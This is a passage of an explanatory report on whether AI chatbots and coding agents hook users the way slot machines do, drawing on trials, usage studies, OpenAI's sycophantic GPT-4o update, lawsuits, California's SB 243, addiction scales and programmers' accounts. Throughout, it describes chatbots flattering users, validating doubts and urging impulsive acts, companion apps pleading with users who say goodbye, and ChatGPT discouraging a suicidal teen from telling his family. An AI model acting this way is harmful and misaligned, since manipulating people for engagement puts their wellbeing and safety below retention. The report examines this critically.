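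By the end, people in the flattered group were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The gap between these two preferences was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The flattered group was also a little less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 points against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Flattery made no difference to their general emotional wellbeing. These effects are small, and the researchers chose topics on which uncritical support would do the most harm. Like the British participants, the people in this trial had a fixed number of sessions and earned a bonus for completing them, so their attendance does not show whether the chatbot drew them back.

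Another paper, *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), tested whether flattery leads people to ask a chatbot more subjective personal questions over time. Such questions became more common with all the models over three weeks, but the increase was statistically significant only with a flattering one. The direct test found no difference between the trends for the flattering and balanced models (p = 0.99), so the study doesn't show that flattery increased reliance.

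Warmth and flattery are hard to separate. When Kirk and colleagues made their model warmer, it also became more sycophantic, scoring 37 percent on a standard test at the coldest setting and 89 percent at the warmest. Agreement could therefore explain some of the apparent appeal of friendliness in their trial. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately, giving both supportive and critical replies in either a friendly, human-like style or a machine-like one. Agreement raised people's intention to return, and style had no significant effect on it. But each person read only one reply, and a friendly style may take longer to have an effect.

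### Approval on every turn

The flattering chatbots in these trials were predictable, unlike slot machines. They were instructed to support the user and did so throughout the conversation, which in Skinner's terms is closer to a food pellet for every press of the lever than to a variable-ratio schedule. People preferred these chatbots anyway. For advice and companionship, then, reliable approval can be enough to make people want to return, even without unpredictable rewards.

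The trials can't rule out that unpredictability also matters, because they did not vary it. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, used the same sampling temperature for every version of their chatbot, so any pull from random variation would have affected all the groups alike and not shown up as a difference between them. The idea that random variation draws people back comes largely from researchers who inspected chatbot interfaces and drew an analogy with gambling, as in a study that Iyer (2025) summarises in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*.

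A chatbot's hint that it has one more thing to say is the tactic most like a slot machine, because the user stays to find out what the message is. The hint resembles what Schüll calls teasing. But the user knows a message is coming and can see it with one reply, while a gambler doesn't know whether the next spin will pay anything.

The participants talked about quarrels, feelings, politics and history, where an answer can please without being correct. None of them asked for code, which can fail to run. A coding agent's approval does little for a programmer whose tests still fail, so these results apply to companion apps and to chatbots that people use for personal advice, but they don't explain why developers keep prompting late at night.

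## What deployed products, usage records and company documents show

In those trials, researchers chose the farewells and set the level of warmth. Pricing can't show whether companies build their own products to bring people back, which is half of the claim about sellers. For slot machines, the Ontario design documents settle the question by showing how the virtual stops map onto the visible ones. Researchers have nothing as exact for chatbots, but they can inspect the products, study usage records, and read what companies and their employees say about their aims.

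### Four features of eight chatbots

In *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* (2025), M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yun examined Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and Replika. They compared the interfaces with research on addiction and, according to Iyer's summary, found four features that could make people dependent: unpredictable answers, text that appears gradually, notifications, and agreeable replies. Inspecting an interface can show that a feature exists and resembles something in a casino, but not how strongly it affects anyone or why the company included it.

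Of the features that resemble slot machines, unpredictable answers are the least likely to be deliberate. Shen and Yun connect them with the dopamine that uncertain rewards release. Sampling, vague prompts and hard tasks all produce them without anyone intending it, and AI companies compete to make their models succeed more often. A company that wanted the slot machine effect would have to make its model succeed less often than it could, and neither OpenAI's statements nor its employees' accounts of internal tests describe the company doing this.

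Chatbots also have a practical reason to show text gradually. Five of the eight chatbots showed answers word by word, while Gemini and Copilot faded them in. Shen and Yun compare this to a slot machine's graphics because it signals that a reward is coming. But a model produces its text one token at a time, so people who see the words as they are produced can start reading at once and stop a bad answer early. Spinning reels only delay the result. A chatbot that finished an answer and then released it slowly for effect would be closer to the reels, but someone looking only at the screen couldn't detect this.

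Notifications are the clearest engagement device on the list. Character.AI's characters can start conversations, and the platform emails users when they do. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the platform, describes emails from characters that are new to the user and calls this a growth hacking technique. A chatbot can answer questions without sending email, so the most likely purpose is to bring people back. A casino can also write to players who have gone home, although a slot machine can't. Shen and Yun suggest that users may take such a message from a chatbot as a sign that it cares about them.

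Agreeable replies are harder to classify. Shen and Yun found that ChatGPT often agreed with users whether or not they were right, and that Replika used language that made people feel heard. Feeling heard is roughly what customers want from a companion app. Agreeing with a false claim is a fault in a general chatbot, but it may persist because users like it.

The design advice that Iyer reports from the paper is modest and wouldn't change a chatbot's answers. Shen and Yun want companies to make notifications easy to switch off, and to teach users of companion apps that a chatbot isn't human and can't replace real-world contact.

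Other researchers use the broader term "dark patterns". The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, defines them as "deceptive or manipulative design choices" that may undermine people's autonomy or wellbeing (CDT, 2026). It traces the risks of chatbots to their interfaces as well as their models. The source of a risk affects how a company can fix it, because a company can stop an email campaign in a day but has to retrain or re-instruct a model to change its manner.

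How general chatbots behave is a poor guide to how companion apps behave. *DarkBench* (2025), a set of tests for dark patterns in models' replies, includes a category for attempts to retain the user. It leaves out "confirmshaming", or making people feel guilty for refusing something, partly because chatbots rarely manipulate emotions in that way. But De Freitas and colleagues found pleas and complaints in companion apps' replies when users said goodbye.

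### What people use chatbots for, and how often

Several OpenAI employees worked on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of chatbot use. It reports that by July 2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week on ChatGPT's consumer plans, or about 26 messages each. A slot machine player making 600 spins an hour places 26 bets in under three minutes.

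A language model sorted about 1.1 million messages by topic, without any human reading them. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80 percent. Programming accounted for 4.2 percent, relationships and personal reflection for 1.9 percent, and games and role-play for 0.4 percent. The last two categories total only 2.3 percent, but 2.3 percent of 18 billion weekly messages is more than 400 million.

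People who signed up for ChatGPT earlier sent more messages, and use grew within every group that joined at the same time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth to better models and to people discovering new uses. A growing habit would produce the same pattern. The measure is also messages per weekly active user, which excludes anyone who has stopped using ChatGPT. If the least interested people leave first, the average rises even when nobody who stays is using it more.

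*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed complete ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and lost interest. Even these established users averaged only about four exchanges a day, or 2,752 over 714 days.

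One change in these histories is due to ChatGPT's design. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of its suggestions about what to do next rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, with a marked increase after GPT-4o's release in 2024. Users followed a suggestion in 18.3 percent of all exchanges and passed one over in 24.6 percent, so they followed about 43 percent of the suggestions.

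Such offers partly resemble the farewell hint that kept people longest in the trial by De Freitas and colleagues, because both give the user a reason to send another message. But an offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list tells users what they will get, and many people may want the list. A longer conversation also gives the user more suggestions to follow.

Companion apps appear to take up far more of their users' time, though the evidence is weaker. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* cites Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer as saying that users spend an average of about two hours a day on the platform. The figure comes from an executive and may cover only the days when people use the app. If it is roughly right, users spend about 20 times as long with Character.AI as people in the MIT and OpenAI trial spent with ChatGPT.

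Far fewer people use AI companions that intensively. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey, found that 20.2 percent of respondents had tried one. Of those, 31.1 percent had used one only once or twice and 7.6 percent used one daily, so daily users were about 1.5 percent of the sample.

### Heavy users and problem gamblers

Some people use ChatGPT much more than others. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a separate paper from OpenAI's, with the same main title), collected 202,590 conversations from histories donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had 60 conversations and the mean was 162. A quarter of the users had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more.

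These numbers imply that the heaviest quarter of users had at least 58 percent of all conversations. Even if every user in the three lighter quarters had the maximum for their quarter (15, 60 and 193 conversations), together they would account for only about 83,900. Part of the gap between heavy and light users reflects how long they had been using ChatGPT, since some histories go back to December 2022. The participants do paid online microtasks, so they may not be typical users.

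Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with WildChat, a public collection of logs from a third-party chatbot service built on OpenAI's models. Almost 95 percent of its 2.6 million users had only one conversation, while 837 met the same threshold as the donors. A random sample of 300 of those 837 averaged 418 conversations each, which implies that the whole group produced about 7 percent of all the conversations. The large share of users who left after one conversation is evidence against the idea that unpredictable answers hook people by themselves, though those users may have moved to a different chatbot.

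The figure usually cited for gambling is the share of revenue that comes from problem gamblers, which Schüll puts at 30 to 60 percent. Stop Predatory Gambling's *The demographic sources of Ontario gambling revenue*, a campaign group's summary of a report for the Ontario Problem Gambling Research Centre, puts it at 60 percent for gambling machines and 35 percent for all gambling. NHPR's *Most casino revenue in Massachusetts comes from problem gamblers* (2024) reports 90 percent, based on research at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, but despite the headline, that figure also includes people at risk of becoming problem gamblers.

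| Record | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario gambling machines | Problem gamblers | 60% of revenue |
| All gambling in Ontario | Moderate and severe problem gamblers | 35% of revenue |
| Legal gambling in Massachusetts | Problem and at-risk gamblers | 90% of revenue |
| ChatGPT users in four countries | Heaviest quarter of users | At least 58% of conversations |
| WildChat | The 0.03% of users with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days | About 7% of conversations |

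In the gambling rows, researchers classify people by the harm or loss of control they report, then look at how much those people spend. In the chatbot rows, the studies rank people by how much they use the product. That ranking must produce a heavy-using group even if everyone is content, just as a small share of library members probably borrows most of the books.

If problem gamblers are a fraction p of players and each spends k times as much as other players, their share of revenue is pk / (pk + 1 − p). If one in ten machine players were a problem gambler, each would have to lose 13.5 times as much as an ordinary player for the group to account for 60 percent of revenue. Nobody outside the AI companies can do this calculation for a chatbot, because they don't know how many users have lost control. Heavier use also doesn't raise k on a flat subscription, since someone who sends 13 times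 as many prompts as another customer pays the same.

A British study shows how researchers could get a comparable figure. In 2014 NatCen, a social research institute, surveyed 4,001 people who played gambling machines in betting shops and held a loyalty card from one of three bookmakers. It linked their answers about problem gambling with the bookmakers' records of their play to estimate the share of losses that came from problem gamblers.

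OpenAI has already made a similar link, matching more than 4,000 survey responses to users' accounts for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The survey mainly asked whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion, so it doesn't show whether they could stop using it. The study also used software to look for signs of emotional involvement in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most signs, the majority of users showed the sign in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations or never. The top tenth of users showed these signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

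Over three months, the signs mostly stayed level or became rarer, but a small group of users showed them more often. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase. In the accompanying four-week trial, the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of participants. Because participants were randomly assigned to conditions, this is some evidence that design affects the heaviest use as well as average use.

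OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) regularly breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, age group and region, with data up to September 2026. Its charts don't show what share of messages the heaviest users send.

### What OpenAI measures and what it tested

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful.

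The return rate differs from the casino's measure, time on device. Someone who looks up a recipe for two minutes every evening counts as a daily user, while someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours every Saturday counts only as a weekly one. A casino would value the second person far more. But the return rate doesn't show whether people come back because the product is useful or out of habit, and a company that tries to raise it may increase either.

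*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that some colleagues asked why that would matter. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure.

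That month, engineers prepared many versions of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups of users. Users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered people and was too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25.

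Users complained at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, but says it did not intend this. Its teams traced the fault to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

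If engineers make many versions of a product and managers pick the one that brings the most people back, traits that bring people back tend to survive, whether they are useful or merely flattering. This can happen even if no one at OpenAI set out to make the product habit-forming. A slot machine's designer decides to make the jackpot symbol land just off the payline. OpenAI's managers acted less directly, releasing a version because it scored well even though their own colleagues had warned them about it. The test can't show that flattery caused the extra visits, since the versions differed in other ways, including how well they handled science and coding.

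The withdrawal shows that public embarrassment could outweigh a good rate of users returning. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the earlier version it restored was also too flattering, and the company kept that version to preserve gains in mathematics, science and coding. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a less validating model, and ChatGPT now encourages people to take breaks in long sessions.

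Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. The memo he linked to set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. The target shows that OpenAI treated daily use as a number to raise, as well as a sign that the product was useful. It doesn't show an intention to addict anyone, since most businesses want more customers. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* later reported record numbers of daily and weekly users.

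OpenAI also began letting customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "candid". The default probably matters more than the choice for most people, since 74.8 percent of those in the British survey who used chatbots at least weekly said they didn't change the tone settings.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) criticises AI companies for rarely defining addiction or monitoring it. OpenAI has measured something close to it. Its safety team examined a sample of conversations after the release of GPT-5 and estimated that 0.15 percent of users, or 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. This estimate doesn't measure compulsive use, so it would miss someone who compulsively asks for code or trivia.

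All of this evidence concerns one company's general-purpose chatbot, so it doesn't show how the makers of coding agents or companion apps choose between versions of their products.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself, filed one in August. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. The suits were still pending when their article appeared, and OpenAI's legal responsibility for the deaths had not been established.

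After the Raine suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so the people who talk longest may have the least protection. The company did not say that it wanted conversations to be long.

Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that training chatbots "to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm was foreseen. Her concern dates from around 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology and some of its users had fallen in love with their chatbots. Her account is evidence that people at OpenAI knew of the danger, but it is not a court finding that the company designed ChatGPT to be addictive.

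### A ban on unpredictable rewards

California's legislature briefly included a restriction on gambling-like rewards in SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots. Early drafts required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. The same clause covered "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It appears in an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee and in a July 2025 analysis for a California Assembly committee. A later analysis from the California Legislature called the practice a "variable reinforcement schedule". The Transparency Coalition.AI and an association of child psychiatrists supported the bill, and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it.

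Legislators replaced the clause with a requirement for a clear notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, as the bill's text on the CalMatters website shows. California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis of the September 4 version, describes a bill about disclosure, self-harm and minors.

According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the enacted law requires companies to take measures to keep sexually explicit material from minors and, from July 2027, to report annually on how often they refer users to crisis services. They must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. The provision left in the law that most resembles a gambling rule requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

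The deleted clause would have been hard to apply. A gambling regulator can check a slot machine's rewards because they are sums of money with fixed odds, and Harrigan and Dixon could go through every possible outcome of a game. A chatbot's reward is presumably a good or pleasing answer, and no company can deliver good answers at regular intervals. Read literally, the clause could have covered every chatbot that sometimes fails. If a court had counted only deliberate prizes, such as points or gifts, the clause would have missed most of what critics object to.

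The bill's wording on engagement was broader and could have covered Character.AI's emails, the pleas that De Freitas and colleagues recorded, and perhaps any improvement that led people to use a companion more. Neither part dealt directly with flattery, which appealed to people in the trials without being unpredictable. The bill also applied only to companion platforms, so it left out coding agents, the products whose users most often compare them to slot machines.

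## Surveys, addiction scales and personal accounts

Usage records can show how often people open a chatbot, but finding out whether they could stop requires asking them. The claim that people use AI products against their own interest therefore rests mainly on questionnaires, forum posts and programmers' accounts of their own behaviour.

In compulsive use, a person has lost control over their use and continues despite harm. Two milder conditions can look similar. Dependence is when people routinely rely on a tool because it is useful but largely keep control over their use, as an accountant does with spreadsheets. Overreliance is trusting a system's output more than its accuracy warrants, which a person can do on their first day with a chatbot.

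### How researchers build an addiction scale

An addiction scale is a questionnaire on which people rate statements about their own behaviour, usually to produce a total score. Scales for chatbots often start from six components of behavioural addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths described in 2005. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, by M. Karen Shen and four colleagues, defines them roughly as follows:

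- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Tolerance: the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- Withdrawal: the person feels bad when they can't do it.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel.
- Conflict: it interferes with other parts of life.
- Relapse: the person tries to cut down and fails.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, lists nine similar criteria for internet gaming disorder and requires at least five within 12 months. Addiction to chatbots has no official diagnosis, so researchers have written their own tests.

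In *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 64 Chinese students to rate how dependent they felt on chatbots from 1 to 9, and interviewed the 31 who scored above the average of 7.88. They wrote 51 statements based on the interviews and on existing scales for smartphones, social media, short videos and gaming. They then collected usable answers from 547 students and used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. This left 20 statements in four groups, which were uncontrollability, withdrawal, mood modification and negative impact.

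A second survey of 687 students supported the same four groups. Scores also rose with frequency of use, loneliness and social media addiction scores. These results show that the statements measure something consistently, but they don't show that it is an addiction, because the scores were compared only with other questionnaires, not with a clinician's judgement of who had lost control.

Researchers often borrow more directly than this. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' views of AI dependence, changed the statements it borrowed only by adding "chatbot" after "AI". In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Frontiers in Psychology, 2026), Dagnino, Fante and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from ones for smartphones, computers, social media and, in one case, fast food.

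Borrowed statements cause trouble when they would be worrying from a gambler but describe ordinary working life for an AI user. A gambler who plans to play more will probably lose more, but an office worker who plans to use AI more may have just taken a training course. On a dependence scale by Zhang, Leng and Xu, planning to use AI more raises a person's score even when the purpose is "to enhance performance". The table lists statements from that scale, and from the questionnaires in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, with innocent reasons for agreeing with them.

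| Component | Statement, in brief | Source | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Thoughts about the chatbot linger | Fang and colleagues | The person is using it for an interesting project |
| Tolerance | Intends to use AI more to perform better | Zhang, Leng and Xu | The person is learning a useful tool |
| Withdrawal | Is uncomfortable when not allowed to use AI | Zhang, Leng and Xu | Work is harder without it |
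| Mood modification | Turns to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety | Fang and colleagues | The person was stuck and it helped |
| Conflict | Loses sleep through excessive use | Fang and colleagues | A deadline |
| Relapse | Has tried to cut down and failed | Fang and colleagues | An employer expects its use |

The last two rows are better evidence of compulsive use than the first four, but a single score can hide which kind of evidence it reflects. Fang and colleagues' questionnaire on problematic use has 11 statements, rated from 1 to 5. Suppose one person gives a 5 to the statements about lingering thoughts, opening the chatbot without planning to, spending more and more time on it and relieving helplessness, and a 1 to the rest. Another gives a 5 to losing sleep, failing to cut down, putting off necessary tasks and continuing despite problems, and a 1 to the rest. Both average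 about 2.5, though only the second person describes compulsive use.

The same mixture weakens one of the trial's findings. People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day scored higher on problematic use, but one of the questionnaire's 11 statements is about spending more and more time on the chatbot, so part of the link may come from this overlap.

*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) counts at least seven instruments for measuring such use, with few studies behind each. Researchers disagree about what the scores mean. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* treats scores on an eight-item dependence scale as a degree of reliance and explicitly not as evidence of addiction. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) reports a scale built on the DSM-5's nine gaming criteria. The researchers concluded that it identified psychological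 vulnerability and dependence on emotional reward rather than functional reliance. If other groups find the same, a carefully built scale could distinguish people who are struggling from people who simply use AI a lot for practical tasks.

### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) object to the idea of ChatGPT addiction in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*. They note that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, and they count at least four ChatGPT addiction scales, all of which follow the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that researchers need convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble managing ordinary life) before calling a behaviour addictive. They find no such evidence in existing research on chatbots. Using the label anyway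 could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

Much of what Dagnino and colleagues found supports this objection. Of their 37 studies, 17 came from China and 20 used college or university students, and most surveyed people only once. One study meant to measure a behavioural problem combined statements about being unable to stop with statements about ChatGPT being like an intimate friend or always preferring it for finding information. Studies that measured addiction-like use consistently linked it to depression, and one linked compulsive ChatGPT use to burnout, anxiety and poor sleep. These findings don't establish whether the use or the problems came first. Dagnino and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and their search ended in July 2025, before most people had used a coding agent.

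They also think the borrowed criteria can miss harm. A gambling machine doesn't simulate understanding, so a scale modelled on gambling is poorly suited to detecting when someone, such as a lonely teenager, has come to prefer a chatbot to human company. The same scale could still count a contented programmer as addicted.

Shen and colleagues, replying to Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, accept that treating everyday behaviour as an illness is a mistake, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. As evidence of harm, they cite forum posts by people who say they can't stop. Their point is fair, because a survey average can look healthy while some users are in serious trouble. But the forum posts don't support the addiction scales, because they are people's own descriptions, not questionnaire scores.

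The link between chatbot use and wellbeing seems to depend on what people use the chatbot for. In a survey that Shen and colleagues summarise, Xing Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that dependence on chatbots was associated with depression and anxiety, and moderately with dependence on the internet and smartphones. But people who used chatbots mainly to look up information reported greater wellbeing. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found lower wellbeing among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially those who used them most intensively. Chatbots may have been replacing human contact for these people, or unhappy people may have been more likely to seek out a chatbot for companionship and then use it heavily.

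*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users at two points in time. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing, which fits the first explanation better. But something else, such as a breakup or a move to a new city, could lead someone both to keep using a companion and to see fewer friends. Lower wellbeing is a harm, but it doesn't show that people have lost control over their use.

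### What 119 software practitioners reported

Programmers are the people who most often compare their tools to slot machines, but most of these studies leave them out. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software practitioners in 17 countries. They wrote 18 questions, five on dependence, three on overreliance and ten on addiction-related behaviour, and had a licensed psychologist review them to keep out clinical language. All but one of the questions used a five-point scale from "Never" to "Very Often". In an open question, they asked people to imagine arriving at work without access to their AI tools and describe how this would affect their daily tasks.

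| Behaviour | Answers to the fixed questions | Answers about a day without AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Most often or very often thought about using AI, planned to use it more and used it when uncertain | 45 people (38%) expected slower or harder work |
| Overreliance | About half often or very often put AI ahead of documentation or colleagues, but most would not put its code into production without human review | 19 people (16%) treated AI as their preferred source of help, and some would wait for it to come back |
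| Addiction-related behaviour | On most of the ten questions, more than half answered "Often" or "Very Often" | A few called the absence annoying, tedious or draining, while 35 people (29%) expected little or no effect |

The two columns differ most in the last row. The addiction symptoms people frequently reported included spending more time with AI than intended, planning to rely on it less and failing, and feeling restless without it. In their written answers, though, people rarely described losing control. One said he would switch to Google and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. De Souza Santos and colleagues give more weight to the written answers and conclude that the main pattern is useful dependence, with some overreliance and little sign of compulsion.

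That reading is reasonable, but the open question was unlikely to reveal compulsive use. It asked how a day without AI would affect people's tasks, so someone who regularly prompted an agent until three in the morning had no reason to mention it. The fixed-choice answers are also hard to take at face value. A clear majority said they frequently ignored coworkers or meetings and trusted AI to do the work, which would be remarkable if literally true. Answers were also similar across the ten addiction questions, possibly because some people kept ticking the same part of the scale. The team removed responses with obvious patterns or contradictions, but that wouldn't catch every case.

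The survey can't be used to estimate how common any of this is among programmers, and de Souza Santos and colleagues say they didn't design it for that. They recruited mainly through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and spread recruitment across continents to get a variety of experiences. They also sent the same link to professional mailing lists, so they can't tell which participants came from which source or how many people declined. Everyone in the sample already used AI at work, and more than a quarter were data scientists. The team also didn't statistically validate the questions, so it would be unclear what a high score meant even if the sample were random.

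### The forum study

Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for discussions of chatbot addiction and selected 794 posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. They kept the 334 in which the writer reported their own addictive use. Three researchers classified the entries and reached good agreement after tightening their definitions. The team also checked some ideas from Shen and Yoon's earlier inspection of chatbot interfaces against users' descriptions.

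| Type | Entries | What users most often said drew them in |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 125 | Interacting with fictional characters or celebrities (30), escaping from daily life (22) |
| Companionship | 86 | An intimate relationship with the chatbot (33) |
| Endless questions | 13 | Looking for information (6) |

The researchers did not assign a type to the other 110 entries. Among the 197 entries that described symptoms, 109 mentioned salience, 63 conflict, 45 relapse and 38 withdrawal. These symptoms match Griffiths' list partly because the researchers used his components to guide their classification. But they found no tolerance in the usual sense of needing more time for the same effect, and instead saw people opening more conversations or using chatbots for more purposes.

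Some entries closely fit the definition of compulsive use. One user described talking to bots until early morning with work a few hours later, giving up writing fan fiction, and putting off quitting for a long time before cancelling the subscription. Another kept deleting ChatGPT accounts and coming back. Shen and colleagues paraphrase the entries to protect privacy, so readers can't check the wording, but efficiency alone is unlikely to explain all of these cases.

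The posts offer little support for the idea that unpredictable rewards keep people using chatbots. Shen and colleagues call the main attraction the "AI Genie", by which they mean users' ability to get exactly what they want with minimal effort. Of the nine contributing design features in their tables, the most common are customisation and the chatbot's limitless nature. Unpredictable answers are not among the nine, although Shen and Yoon had included them in an earlier list. One person, though, said that the variety of new responses made AI search more addictive than ordinary browsing. The role-players sound more like Mollie, the video poker player who wanted to stay in the machine zone, than like a gambler hoping for a jackpot.

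The methods that helped people stop support the same conclusion. Simply trying to break the habit, often by deleting the app or account, helped in 13 cases and failed in 15. But 18 of the 19 role-players who turned to hobbies or other outlets, such as writing stories or playing with human partners, found this helpful. Writing their own stories would have been a poor substitute if they had mainly been hooked on uncertain results.

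UBC Science's announcement of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), describes the genie-like quality as fuelling addiction. Forum posts can't establish that because they record what people believe drew them in, and the study has no comparison group of users who had the same unlimited stories and stopped without difficulty.

### Programmers who stayed up prompting

In January 2026 the software developer Armin Ronacher published a similar account of coding agents, *Agent Psychosis*. He says that after the developer Peter Steinberger got him hooked on Claude, he went without sleep and spent two months prompting excessively. He built many tools he barely used. Building had become so easy that using or polishing the results felt hard by comparison. He felt productive throughout. He also describes circles of developers who praise each other's creations without examining them,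 so nobody outside checks whether the work is good.

Ronacher still calls agents "a huge productivity boost" and mentions converting an entire software library to another programming language in a well-prepared session that used only 2.2 million tokens. He objects to letting agents run without supervision or critical thought. His account resembles the gambler's in one respect, since his feeling of success no longer depended on the result.

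Axios collected several more accounts. Andrej Karpathy said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December 2025 and now spends 16 hours a day directing groups of agents. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that he had been up for 19 hours and hadn't slept until five in the morning. When a founder boasted that his chief technology officer had been awake for 36 hours, Tan replied that this was unhealthy and that he spoke from experience. Quentin Rousseau, who makes the most direct comparison with slot machines, eventually needed prescription sleep medication. The blogger Simon Willison also saw elements of gambling in how people use these tools.

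These people describe real harm, mostly lost sleep, and some recognised it at the time. But none describes trying and failing to cut down, a part of compulsive use that dozens of the Reddit entries report. Rousseau comes closest, though it was his sleep he couldn't control.

Stories like these can prove that an experience occurs and suggest what to measure, but they can't show how common it is. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, so if only one in a million developed a serious problem, more than a thousand people could still report one. People who find a coding agent useful and stop work at a normal hour rarely write about it, and journalists rarely interview them. The accounts are also not independent of each other. Axios quotes Ronacher, whose enthusiasm came from Steinberger.

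Novelty could explain part of the behaviour. Karpathy's long days began the month he handed all his coding over to agents, and he said he was trying to find out what was possible. A programmer whose tools have suddenly become much more capable has good reason to spend a few intense months with them. Ronacher's account also fits, since he says his worst two months are behind him, although he still wonders how often he is the one who should step away from the machine. Nobody has followed a group of such users long enough to see whether most of them settle down.

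Competition is another explanation. Karpathy's nervousness about unspent tokens at the end of the month may look like a craving, but he says he wants to keep up with everyone else. Rousseau thinks founders are especially prone to overuse, and founders have always worked long hours. As Axios points out, programmers were pulling all-nighters to meet deadlines long before AI.

*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026), a case study, shows how hard it is to separate the deadline's effects from the tool's. One of the researchers, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks building a system that makes teaching documents accessible to disabled people, using up two to four of Anthropic's most expensive individual subscriptions every week. He kept 88 field notes as he worked, so the record is less vulnerable to selective memory than a blog post written afterwards. The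 paper's ethics section describes the sustained work as harmful and reports "obsessive tool use", neglect of personal relationships and physical strain.

The project began under a federal accessibility deadline of April 2026, which made a conventional approach infeasible. When the government extended the deadline by a year, the work shifted from emergency response to making the system robust, and the code changed less quickly. The earlier pace therefore looks more like a response to pressure than compulsion, though the new phase may have required fewer changes. Davis and colleagues still partly blame the tools, because agents make it practical to keep up an extreme pace for longer than is healthy.

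One of the Reddit users had the opposite experience. They started using Character.AI heavily during a stressful, isolating job, and after leaving the job they kept deleting and reinstalling the app and losing hours at night.

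## Trials and field studies of AI at work

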